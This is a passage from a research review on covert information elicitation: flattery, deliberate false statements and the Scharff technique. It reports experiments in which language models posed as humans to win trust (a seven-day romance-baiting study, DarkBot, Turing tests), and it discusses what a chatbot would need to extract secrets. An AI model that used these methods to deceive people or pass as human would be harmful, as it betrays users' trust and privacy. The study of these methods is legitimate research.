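| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. Agreement made a neutral chatbot seem more genuine but a complimentary one less so. Sun and Wang suggest that pleasing signals start to look strategic when they accumulate. The differences are small, and the effect on trust is estimated indirectly from the authenticity ratings. Even so, the chatbot that both complimented users and agreed with them did worst, which suggests that more flattery is not always better.

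Neither of these papers measured disclosure, although both experiments could have included a count of the personal details people revealed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats described real quarrels, and Sun and Wang kept the conversation logs. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) did study disclosure, but it varied whether the chatbot posed as a companion who remembered the user or as a stranger, not how much the chatbot praised the user. When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger, so a warmer relationship does not always make people more comfortable disclosing.

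### From liking to secrets

The case for flattery as an elicitation method rests largely on outcomes other than disclosure.

| Study | Who gave the praise | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon | People, in many earlier studies | Liking and performance ratings |
| Chan and Sengupta | A store's leaflet | Attitudes and choice of coupon |
| Fogg and Nass | A computer | Mood and liking |
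| Cheng and colleagues | Language models | Trust, intention to return, judgments of the conflict |
| Sun and Wang | A language model | Trust and intention to keep using it |
| Evans and colleagues | An interrogator | Disclosure, with praise and reassurance combined |

Daniel's praise will get the delivery date out of Ines only if she likes him more because of it, talks more because she likes him, mentions the date while talking, and doesn't notice that he wanted it. There is good evidence that praise increases liking, but much less evidence for the other steps.

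People can reveal more to someone without liking or trusting them more. In *The Effectiveness of Army Field Manual Interrogation Approaches for Educing Information* (2018), Duke, Wood and colleagues accused 120 people of cheating on a test, which half of them had done. Some faced an interrogator who stressed the benefits of cooperating, and others faced one who stressed the risks of holding back. Both groups reported high rapport, but the guilty admitted more to the interrogator who stressed the risks. CREST mentions research in which wrongly guessing what someone was thinking lowered their trust but led them to provide more information. Similarly, in the chatbot experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the versions that people trusted less collected more personal details.

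It is also unclear whether people who talk more when flattered reveal the fact they are guarding. A flattered engineer could speak for half an hour about bearings and never mention the warehouse. None of the studies in the table varied only praise while people tried to protect a particular piece of information. An experiment could do this fairly easily by giving participants a fact to guard, praising half of them and counting how many in each group revealed it.

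Concealment is the least studied link. People notice heavy flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. But people can recognize flattery without recognizing its purpose. Ines might decide that Daniel wants a client, or a date, and never suspect that he is interested in her delivery schedule. In the flattery studies described here, researchers did not ask participants what they thought the flatterer was trying to learn.

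Practitioners may still be right that flattery works. They have seen far more real approaches than laboratory researchers have, and even if flattery only prolongs a conversation, it gives the elicitor more chances. It is well established that flattery makes people like the flatterer, but the claim that it gets them to reveal secrets is a plausible guess.

Sun and Wang found that praise is likely to backfire when it comes with constant agreement. Praise may also work less well in front of an audience. In *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, Peck and Levashina (2017) pooled studies of the tactics candidates and employees use to make a good impression, including flattery. In interviews, these tactics had somewhat more effect in laboratories than in real settings, and more effect on the person receiving them than on an onlooker. A private chat with a language model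 has no onlookers. CREST also warns that people from some cultures, such as Chinese or Russian people, may find kindness patronizing.

The effect of flattery also depends on the target's state of mind. HKUST reports that Chan and Sengupta's leaflet had no effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. Writing about something they wanted to change in themselves made flattery more powerful, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. Ines, after her bad spring, might be easier to flatter than a colleague who has just won an award.

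## Deliberate false statements and the Scharff technique

A deliberate false statement is a claim that an elicitor knows or suspects is wrong and makes so that the target will correct it. For example, Daniel, the false consultant, might say to Ines, "I suppose the shipyard had all its pumps by April." She knows that a batch is still in her company's warehouse, and she may say so before considering whether she should.

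Ines probably wants to correct Daniel for several ordinary reasons. Her silence would look like agreement. A correction would help him by keeping a mistake out of his market survey, and it would show that she knows her business. He also hasn't asked her anything, so she never has to decide whether to answer a question. The agencies' leaflets cite the urge to correct others, which is a plausible but untested explanation.

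A claim can also be a correct guess. If Daniel says, "So the last batch is still in your warehouse," Ines may nod. He seems to know already, so keeping quiet seems pointless, and nodding feels like much less of a betrayal than volunteering the fact. But if Daniel was guessing, he has learned something new from her nod. Most of the experimental evidence on claims of either kind comes from research on the Scharff technique, which is based on one man's way of questioning prisoners.

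### Hanns Scharff

Hanns Scharff (1907–1992) was an interrogator at the Luftwaffe's intelligence center in Oberursel, where he questioned hundreds of captured American and British pilots. According to May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, Scharff first watched his colleagues and studied how prisoners resisted them. Prisoners tried to say little and to work out what the interrogator wanted so that they could withhold it. But they saw no point in hiding what the Germans already knew, so a prisoner who overestimated Scharff's knowledge might reveal a secret in the belief that the Germans already had it.

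Hub Zemke, an American colonel whom Scharff questioned, was sure that he had given something away but said, "I haven't the slightest idea what." Scharff's colleagues admired him too. Such testimony about one gifted individual can't show how much of his success came from his method. After the war, Scharff moved to the United States, advised security agencies and became a mosaic artist.

Psychologists have turned his practice into five tactics, which CREST and May describe in similar terms:

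- The interviewer is friendly and keeps the exchange conversational.
- The interviewer does not press for information and asks few questions, if any.
- The interviewer opens by telling a detailed, accurate story about the subject, to create what researchers call the illusion of knowing it all.
- The interviewer makes claims for the other person to confirm or deny.
- When something new and important comes up, the interviewer treats it as unimportant or already known.

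The opening story impresses the listener, and it also means that someone who wants to appear helpful has to add something the story didn't include. If the interviewer starts with questions instead, that person can appear helpful by sharing facts they suspect the interviewer already has.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all the experiments use the same role-play. A volunteer plays an informant with ties to a group that is planning a bombing. The informant needs help from the police, such as safe passage out of the country, and so must tell them something. But the informant also sympathizes with the group, or fears it, and must not tell the police too much. The volunteer studies a file of facts about the attack and then talks, usually by telephone, to an interviewer who already knows some of those facts. In one of May's experiments, the file contained 24 facts and the interviewer knew 12.

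Other volunteers face the direct approach, in which an interviewer asks a mixture of open and specific questions without revealing what he or she knows. In most of the experiments, researchers use two checklists to measure how far people misjudge their own contribution. Volunteers use the first to mark what they think they revealed and the second to mark what they think the interviewer knew beforehand. Researchers count volunteers as knowing that a fact was new to the interviewer only if they mark it on the first list and not on the second. An interviewer who seems to have known everything can therefore make people underestimate their contribution even if they remember everything they said.

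Unlike Ines, the volunteers have a reason to reveal something. She owes Daniel nothing and can listen to his story without adding to it, so she would feel less pressure, or none, to go beyond what he has said. She could still come to believe that the warehouse is common knowledge.

### Results in the laboratory

In the first test, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, 93 volunteers were interviewed with the Scharff technique, open questions only or specific questions only. The amount of new information they revealed did not differ between the groups, but the Scharff group found it harder to tell what the interviewer was after. May reports that the researchers blamed the lack of difference on a muddled use of the story and the claims. In later experiments, interviewers finished the story before making any claims.

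Most of those experiments favored the technique. *Eliciting human intelligence* covers three of them. In one, people met face to face and were free to lie. Another varied informants' willingness to help and how much they knew. The technique's advantage over direct questions was largest with less cooperative informants. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014), in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, also obtained more new information with it. So did Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, who interviewed each informant three times.

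The main exception is a study of groups. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman (2016) had volunteers work in threes and then interviewed them one by one. The two techniques drew equal amounts of new information. People interviewed with the Scharff technique overestimated how much the other members of their group had revealed, which might be expected to make them more forthcoming, but they did not say more.

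| Experiment | Volunteers | New information, compared with direct questions | Scharff group's estimate of its own contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Eliciting intelligence from sources* | 93 | No difference | Lower than after specific questions |
| *Eliciting human intelligence*, by telephone | 60 | More | Too low |
| The same, face to face | 119 | More when all claims were true | Too low |
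| The same, four kinds of informant | 200 | More | Too low |
| May and colleagues | 90 | More | Too low |
| Granhag and colleagues, groups of three | 180 | Equal | Too low |
| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, three interviews each | 66 | More in total | Too low, but not significantly |
| May, order of claims and questions | 93 | More | Too low |

How the interviewer begins the story seems to matter as well. Scharff used to announce that he already had most of the important information. In two experiments with 60 people each, May compared such an announcement with simply starting the story. Without the announcement, people in one experiment thought the interviewer knew more, and people in the other searched less actively for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge. The announcement may prompt people to check how much the interviewer knows. However, May ended the calls before anyone could reveal anything,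 so the effect on disclosure is unknown.

Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the experiments on the Scharff technique and concluded that the evidence supports three effects: it elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed. Luke did not conclude that the technique hides what the interviewer wants to know.

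Luke also cautioned that researchers have yet to examine some of what Scharff did in the field, and that they need measures more clearly tied to practical results. The usual score, for instance, gives the date of an attack the same weight as a minor detail about the bombers. Another concern is that a small group of researchers, above all Pär Anders Granhag and Simon Oleszkiewicz, ran most of the experiments. They developed both the modern version of the technique and the role-play used to test it, so replications by people with no stake in either would be worth more than another study from the same group.

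### Training police handlers and military officers

Laboratory interviewers follow a script, and the direct approach is a fairly weak baseline. Two Norwegian studies made the test harder by comparing trained professionals with colleagues who could use any method they liked.

In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) studied 64 police handlers, officers experienced with informants. Half learned the Scharff technique before interviewing police trainees who played the informants. The trained handlers seemed less eager for information but collected more of it. They asked an average of 1.3 questions per interview, compared with 8 for the others.

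In the military study, 37 intelligence officers each telephoned two informants, who did not know about each other. The 74 informants were students. Seventeen of the officers had first received two and a half hours of training. The analysis covered 72 interviews, and the table gives averages per interview.

| | Trained officers | Untrained officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 16.4 minutes | 20.3 minutes |
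| Questions asked | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| New facts obtained | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| New facts the informant believed they had given | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Facts the informant believed the officer already had (the case file listed 12) | 13.7 | 5.5 |

The difference in new facts could be due to chance, but the trained officers got about as many with less than a quarter of the questions, and in less time. Informants who had answered dozens of questions felt they had given a lot away, while the trained officers' informants estimated their own contribution fairly accurately.

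That falls short of the laboratory results. On average, neither the trained officers' informants nor the trained handlers' informants underestimated how much they had revealed. About 35% of the trained officers' informants did underestimate it, compared with 13% of the untrained officers' informants. So the main effect of training was to remove an overestimate. Informants were equally willing to talk to trained and untrained officers again.

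The results on concealment are less favorable to the technique. On a seven-point scale, informants rated the ease of telling what the officers wanted at 4.0 for trained officers and 5.3 for untrained ones. But when the researchers checked the informants' guesses against the officers' own lists of what they had sought, the guesses were no less accurate for the trained officers. The laboratory experiments measured concealment with a similar question about how hard the interviewer was to read, so participants who reported feeling unsure might still have guessed correctly.

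The technique could become more effective when it is used on several targets in turn. Trained officers had learned to work what the first informant told them into the story they told the second. Informants interviewed second thought the officer knew 15.4 facts, compared with 11.9 for those interviewed first. Daniel could likewise use what a shipyard worker told him when he talks to Ines.

All the informants in the military study were paid students, and the trained officers reported being somewhat more motivated than the untrained ones. The researchers also asked the trained officers to treat the interviews as a chance to try out the technique. Even so, both studies provide better evidence than the laboratory work does that an ordinary professional can learn the technique quickly.

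### True claims and false ones

All this evidence concerns the full set of tactics used together. There is much less evidence on claims alone, and the evidence on false claims is mixed at best.

The claims in these experiments also differ from the false statement in the leaflets in how much a simple denial can reveal. The Norwegian officers' case file, for example, named two possible shopping malls and two possible dates. An officer could present either date as settled, and a clear "yes" or "no" would reveal which was right. But if the pumps could arrive in any of 12 months, a bare "no" to Daniel's remark about April still leaves 11. He needs Ines to add the right month, and researchers have not measured how often people do that without being asked.

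In studies that compared true and false claims, true ones usually worked better. May and colleagues found that interviewers hid their aims better with true claims than with false ones. In the face-to-face experiment with 119 volunteers, an interviewer who made only true claims obtained more new information than one who mixed true and false claims.

*Eliciting Human Intelligence with the Scharff technique* (Webbink, 2020), a student thesis with 307 participants, compared direct questions with two sets of claims, one with three true claims and the other with two true claims and a false one. Only participants who heard the set with a false claim revealed more new information overall than those asked direct questions. But for obtaining the particular fact that a claim was aimed at, only a true claim worked better than direct questions. It made no difference whether the false claim came first,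 second or third.

These results may be compatible if a false claim leads people to say more without revealing the fact it misstates. A false claim about the date may prompt remarks about the place or the people involved but not the correct date. If so, the method would suit an elicitor who wants general background much better than one who needs a delivery date. But a single student thesis isn't enough to establish this, particularly since its overall result conflicts with that of the earlier experiment.

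Even true claims have produced mixed results. In May's experiment, they drew out more information than specific questions did only when the interviewer made them before asking anything else. They were also the main reason people overestimated the interviewer's knowledge, since people's estimates were roughly correct after the opening story alone. In the military study, informants who heard more claims were more likely to underestimate what they had revealed, but the number of claims was unrelated to the number of new facts they revealed. With only 34 interviews, that analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

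Levtova (2019), in *Eliciting intelligence using the Scharff-technique*, had 252 people play informants online and varied how certain the interviewer's claims sounded and how openly they sought a response. The reworded claims hid the interviewer's aim better than direct questions did and made the interviewer seem more knowledgeable.

Elicitors can't fully act on the finding that true claims work better, because an elicitor who knew which claim was true would not need to ask. At most, the finding supports opening with the version that seems more likely to be true. The leaflets instead describe making a deliberately false claim, a method that the experiments have given little support so far.

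### What a language model would need

A chatbot would first need accurate facts. The Norwegian officers began with 12, and the researchers acknowledge that the technique would be very hard to use on a member of a previously unknown group. Without such facts, a chatbot can sound well informed about marine pumps in general, but it can't make Ines believe that it knows about her warehouse. Software can collect some of these facts from public sources.

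Seeming to know too much could also be a problem. Daniel can say he heard about the warehouse from a friend at the shipyard, but Ines would probably be alarmed if a recipe assistant mentioned it. People may accept a program's wide general knowledge and still feel threatened when it knows specific things about their workplace. A persona with a believable reason to know would help, but nobody seems to have tested how people react.

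Plausible errors should be easier for language models, which already make mistakes without being told to. Users are used to correcting them, so a deliberate error would look like an ordinary one. However, Ines might not care whether a program gets the delivery schedule right, whereas with Daniel she has a professional reputation to keep up. The error also has to be close enough to the truth to be worth correcting, which again requires some knowledge of the truth.

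A model may be less likely than a human interviewer to let new information pass without comment. Cheng and colleagues found that language models affirm their users far more often than people do. If a chatbot responds enthusiastically to Ines's remark about the warehouse, she can tell that the remark mattered. The Scharff technique also avoids pressing for information, but the largest model in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues tended to ask several personal questions in a row.

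Finally, the model would need to record what the target volunteered separately from what the target merely agreed to, since a transcript mixes the two. A model that took every friendly reply as a "yes" would soon be relying on facts it had made up. The researchers in the military study counted only clear answers to a claim and ignored silence or a noncommittal "hmm." Two people applying these rules agreed closely, so the task is manageable.

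No published experiment appears to have tested a language model that uses the Scharff technique on people. The chatbots in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues asked for personal details and did not offer guesses for people to correct. In *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), the targets are instead AI agents on a social network, and the questioning includes Scharff-style claims about what an agent is trying to achieve.

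The closest case involves real people with something to hide. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBot, a system of 11 language-model agents that poses as an ordinary member of hacking forums to gather information for defenders. In 20 matched pairs of forum threads, the threads DarkBot joined gained an average of 3.85 more relevant items over a week than the others. Some of that gain may come simply from having another active participant. Across 104 live conversations, nobody explicitly accused DarkBot of being automated.

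DarkBot asks targeted questions, which makes it closer to the direct approach than to the Scharff technique. Its results suggest that a model can hold a suspicious person's attention while it collects information, but they don't show whether it would do better by making claims instead.

### How a wrong guess backfires

A claim reveals something about the person who makes it. If Daniel names a month that no outsider should know, Ines may wonder who told him. If he is badly wrong, he will no longer seem to know everything, and his next guess will sound like a guess. In the experiment by May and colleagues, true claims made the interviewer seem more knowledgeable than false ones did. The police in the opening story face a related risk, since the supposed informant may have come to find out how much they know. Someone who suspected Daniel could likewise let him talk and learn what his employers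 had already discovered.

A wrong guess can also produce a misleading answer, because the other person may agree with it out of politeness or inattention. Suppose that two delivery dates are equally likely, and that Ines agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If Daniel names one of the dates and she says yes, the probability that he is right rises from 50% to 75%. If she says no, the probability that he is wrong rises from 50% to 87.5%. With other percentages, her denials would still be more reliable than her confirmations as long as she wrongly agrees more often than she wrongly denies.

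This gives an elicitor one reason to prefer a false statement, because people who bother to contradict someone are usually sincere. That reason no longer holds once the target is on guard. If Ines wants to protect the date, she can deny a true claim as easily as a false one, and her "no" becomes the less reliable answer.

The researchers recognize that claims could lead to false information, but say this has not happened in their experiments. However, the students in the military study had their facts on paper in front of them throughout the call. Ines would be relying on her memory of a busy spring, so a confident claim from someone who seems well informed might sway her.

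Errors can then spread from one target to the next. A shipyard worker who isn't listening closely agrees that the pumps are due in June. Daniel mentions June to Ines as something he already knows, and she assumes he has seen a newer schedule than hers. He now has two confirmations of a date he made up. A program that carried every confirmed claim into its next conversation could repeat the same mistake with hundreds of people.

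## Trust built over days by models and by people

Daniel mentioned the regatta to give himself a reason to see Ines again. People may let a delivery date slip at a first meeting, but most share a grievance against their employer, or private doubts about a design, only with someone they have known for a while. An elicitor who wants to learn such things, or to recruit the target, has to build trust over days or months.

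### What keeping in touch requires

Suppose Daniel and Ines exchange messages every day until the regatta. He has to remember that she was repairing her mast and ask how it went. He also has to write first now and then, because someone who only answers does not seem very interested. His story has to stay consistent from week to week, and his replies have to arrive when a busy consultant might send them.

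A plain chatbot, which can't write first, is poorly equipped to build trust over days. It answers within seconds at any hour, often in long, tidy paragraphs. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it may lose the early days of an acquaintance. Without added software, it also can't tell whether a minute or a night has passed since the last message. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's character also tends to be too consistent, whereas real people forget things and contradict themselves a little.

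Gressel and colleagues built an agent that kept summaries of earlier conversations, sometimes messaged first, delayed its replies and made them look like casual texting. They used commercial models without retraining them.

With those gaps filled, a model may be unusually good at paying attention. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, draws on older research on "openers", people whose attentiveness leads others to confide in them. The study suggests that a responsive, agreeable model can have the same effect. Daniel has other work and will sooner or later send Ines a distracted reply, while a model can answer her fortieth message about the mast as carefully as her first.

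### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which weeks of friendly or romantic conversation lead to a fake investment. They interviewed people who had worked in such operations and tested in an experiment whether a model could build the trust.

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks and used four for a pilot. Of the other 32, ten withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with university degrees. Participants were told the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would each chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days in a row. One partner was a person and the other was a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but participants believed both were human. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and replaced Claude during outages. Participants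 could send only text, and the researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals and victims' chats, though each had its own life story and topics. The conversations stayed platonic and moved from small talk to more personal subjects. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real fraud.

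Participants then rated each partner on several questionnaires before learning that one was a model. The model scored higher on every scale. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if participants really trusted both partners equally.

| Scale | What it asks about | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional trust | Talking freely and confiding | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling closer, more positive and less lonely | 0.020 |
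| Reliableness | Keeping promises and plans | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Trusting the partner in chat and sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

More participants also installed the recommended app when the request came from the model (46%) than when it came from the human partner (18%). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and the rest to the person. One participant called the model's persona a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive."

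The persona remained believable despite some bad mistakes. The model forgot one participant's name and once introduced itself again, but people accepted the excuse that it was feeling forgetful. Some participants briefly suspected an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked her partner outright whether he was using AI to write his answers and was reassured when he said he was typing between work projects.

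### How much the experiment can show

The app result is the weaker of the two main findings. The percentages amount to ten of the 22 participants installing the model's app and four installing the person's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Because every participant had both partners, whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the model's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If three did, the figure would be 7%, and if none did, 18%.

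The human partner and the model also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity app respectively, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The model's persona had also mentioned its app two days earlier and claimed to have helped improve it, so participants were being asked to do a small favor for a friend.

The trust scores are more reliable because each participant rated both partners, so the comparison is within each person. But the human partners were university staff, not professionals. They had six hours of training over two days and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that many fear their captors. An experienced intelligence officer would be even harder to compete with. The researchers also don't report how many human partners there were. If there were only a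 few, one or two dull ones could have lowered the human scores considerably.

The quality of the model's conversation is also hard to separate from the amount. The model was available all day and restarted chats that had lapsed. A person who could give one participant the same amount of time might have scored as well. In that case, the model would still have a practical advantage, since few elicitors can spend all day on one target, but the result would not mean that models win more trust per message.

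Neither partner had to get a stranger to answer, which is the hardest part of an approach. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, and participants had agreed to write to them every day for a modest payment. By contrast, Daniel has no university to vouch for him, and Ines can stop replying whenever she likes. Gressel and colleagues attribute all ten withdrawals to lack of time or interest, so the results describe people willing to keep chatting for a week.

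The most important point for elicitation is that neither partner was trying to learn a secret. Confiding in someone and installing an app both show trust, but Ines could do either and still not mention the warehouse. The questionnaire item closest to elicitation, which asked whether participants felt comfortable sharing personal details, belongs to the scale with the weakest difference. Gressel and colleagues kept all the chats, so they could have counted what people revealed to each partner, as Zhan and colleagues did with their chatbots.

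Both models are now old, and current ones would probably forget fewer names, so the experiment may understate what a model can do today. It is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a friendship by text for a week and win more trust than a briefly trained amateur. It provides little evidence about longer friendships, more skilled rivals or guarded targets.

### Closeness after a quarter of an hour

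*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on a much shorter acquaintance. In it, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner of the same gender. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

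Participants read answers written in advance, either by real students or by Google's PaLM 2, which had invented six students and answered as them. In the first of two studies, all 322 participants wrongly believed they were chatting live with a person. Afterwards they rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. The table gives the average ratings.

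| Who wrote the answers | Small talk | Personal questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 4.33 | 3.85 |
| PaLM 2 | 3.82 | 4.48 |

People felt closer to the model on personal questions and closer to the students in small talk, but only the first difference was statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues had instead predicted that people would feel closer to humans, with the widest gap on personal subjects.

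Their explanation is self-disclosure. A word-counting program found more words about the self, emotions and other people in the model's answers to the personal questions than in the students'. Participants used more such words in return, which fits the earlier evidence that people match each other's self-disclosure. But the increase was tiny, from 33.3 to 34.8 on the program's scale, and only just significant (p = 0.049). The measure is also a poor guide to what an elicitor would learn, since "I was so happy to see my friend" scores highly and "the last batch ships in June" scores almost nothing.

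The students who wrote the human answers had a reason to hold back, because they expected another person in the same room to read them. PaLM 2's characters had no privacy to lose. Daniel, who invented his late projects, could just as easily invent a divorce or a dead brother without giving up any privacy. The experiment therefore compares a fictional character with honest strangers, and a human elicitor with a well-prepared persona might have done as well as the model.

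Even so, the study adds to the seven-day experiment by suggesting that a model can also create closeness through what it seems to confide. The answers were written in advance, so neither kind of partner could respond to what a participant had said, and the model's lead cannot have come from attentive listening or constant availability.

### Labelling the partner as an AI

In their second study, Kleinert and colleagues used only the personal questions. They told some participants that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers. Both groups read the same material, so any difference between them had to come from the label.

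| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average closeness | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Average length of the participant's answers, in words | 198 | 182 |
| Score for self-disclosure | 34.1 | 34.1 |

The AI label made people feel less close and write about 8% less, but it did not change the proportion of personal language in their answers. Closeness still grew during the conversation, by about 1.0 point with the AI label and 1.2 with the human one. These figures suggest that an elicitor would lose something, but not very much, by admitting to being a machine.

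The data do not firmly establish the "only" in the paper's full title, which says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human." That claim requires evidence that the label changed the gap between the model's answers and the students', and the researchers' test for such a change was not significant (p = 0.155).

Seeing a label at the start is also different from finding out after a week of friendship, because by then people have already revealed things they might have chosen to withhold.

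### Telling models from people

How likely a target is to find out depends partly on whether people can recognize a model in conversation. Researchers usually study this with a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text chat. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a person and a model at the same time for five minutes. They took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a humanlike character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the published version, adds that the figure fell to 36% without those instructions and that models also passed in a replication with 15-minute chats.

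Other tests have produced less lopsided results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players correctly identified which it was 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and expected Finnish to expose it, because models have less Finnish than English text to train on and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written form. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges picked out the human, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided, which is no better than chance.

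Judges in the Finnish test went wrong most often when they relied on style. Many took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but the model also used slang and left out commas. Questions about memories, feelings and personal tastes worked slightly better. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In Jones and Bergen's test, students from the same campus did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about local details. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses conversations from 284 participants in that research, neither frequent chatbot use nor self-reported knowledge of language models was consistently related to accuracy.

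Human judges did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where they were right 72% of the time. The study placed several people and several models in group chats, and the models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. Segersven and Henttonen had removed this obvious clue by having the model match the length of the human's answers. How easily people can recognize a model therefore depends a good deal on how carefully its operator has set it up.

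All these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine. Targets of elicitation usually have no such warning, and the seven-day experiment suggests that the warning matters. Nearly all the participants who had doubts at first explained them away, but after Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had previously explained away. That is probably right, but the oddities must have been real, because guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The participants also did far better than most judges in the Turing tests. They had spent at least an hour and three quarters with each partner and had a real person for comparison. Long acquaintance may lead the target to trust a model more while also giving them more evidence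 that it is a model, but they will use that evidence only if something makes them wonder whether it is one.

One result counts against the idea that length helps. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people were no better at telling whether a conversation was human or simulated when it was longer. But they were reading group discussions from a social network, not talking to anyone, and even the longest would have been short compared with a week of daily messages.

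### Trust in a known machine

It is still unclear whether trust gained under a human identity survives exposure. A target who learns that Daniel is a program may mind that he is a machine, and may mind even more that he lied. Kleinert and colleagues measured only the first reaction. Gressel and colleagues could have measured both, but they gave their trust questionnaires before the reveal. They also asked participants whether knowing about the AI would have changed their replies, but did not report the answers. One participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," which sounds more like loss than anger, but this is only one comment.

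People form attachments to AI systems they know are artificial. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Most of these companionships seem lukewarm. In most countries, the most common rating of their quality was medium, though nearly half of the Australians who had one rated it as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

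People may reveal a great deal even to a lukewarm AI companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the organization Young Life, in which most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

For some subjects, being a machine may even be an advantage. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) links very personal disclosure to the impressions that the AI is not human, and so will not judge, and that it still follows the user's way of thinking. The researchers caution that people inclined to disclose may simply rate the AI as more like themselves afterwards.

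*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews. Participants worried that a human partner might gossip or pass on screenshots, and one trusted an AI partner more than a best friend. When the AI shared more about itself, people felt invited to share more in return. But the AI's operator may be able to read every word. One AI partner told a participant it would not store what she said, though a model generally cannot control whether conversations are stored.

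So an elicitor may not need a false human identity. An openly artificial companion has no human persona to expose, so its operator only has to hide what the conversations are for. People would probably feel somewhat less close to it and give somewhat shorter answers. For Ines, the choice of identity would also affect what she talked about. She might tell a chatbot about her bad spring, but she would have little reason to discuss pump deliveries with it unless she used it for work. With a consultant in her own trade, the subject would come up naturally.

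Loneliness could make a target more receptive to either a model or a person. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell which caused the other. An experiment suggests that AI use contributes to loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person.

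Most of them had used AI for work and practical tasks, so the finding may not apply to AI companions. If it does, a target who spends weeks talking to a model might also see less of the friends who could have asked who this new acquaintance was.

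## What spies and fraud groups have done with AI

Spies and fraud groups have mostly used language models for smaller jobs than keeping up the week-long friendships that Gressel and colleagues tested. In most published cases, a person ran the conversation while a model translated, drafted messages or looked things up. At least one fraud group has let a chatbot talk to targets directly.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that provide the models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look for misuse of their own services, ban the accounts involved and publish reports on some of them. Their investigators can read what an operator typed into the model, which is unusually direct evidence of intent, but they usually can't see what happened next.

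### Recruitment with no reported AI

Spy recruiters have run a large campaign with no reported use of AI. On June 3, 2026, the domestic security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites to find people with access to sensitive information.

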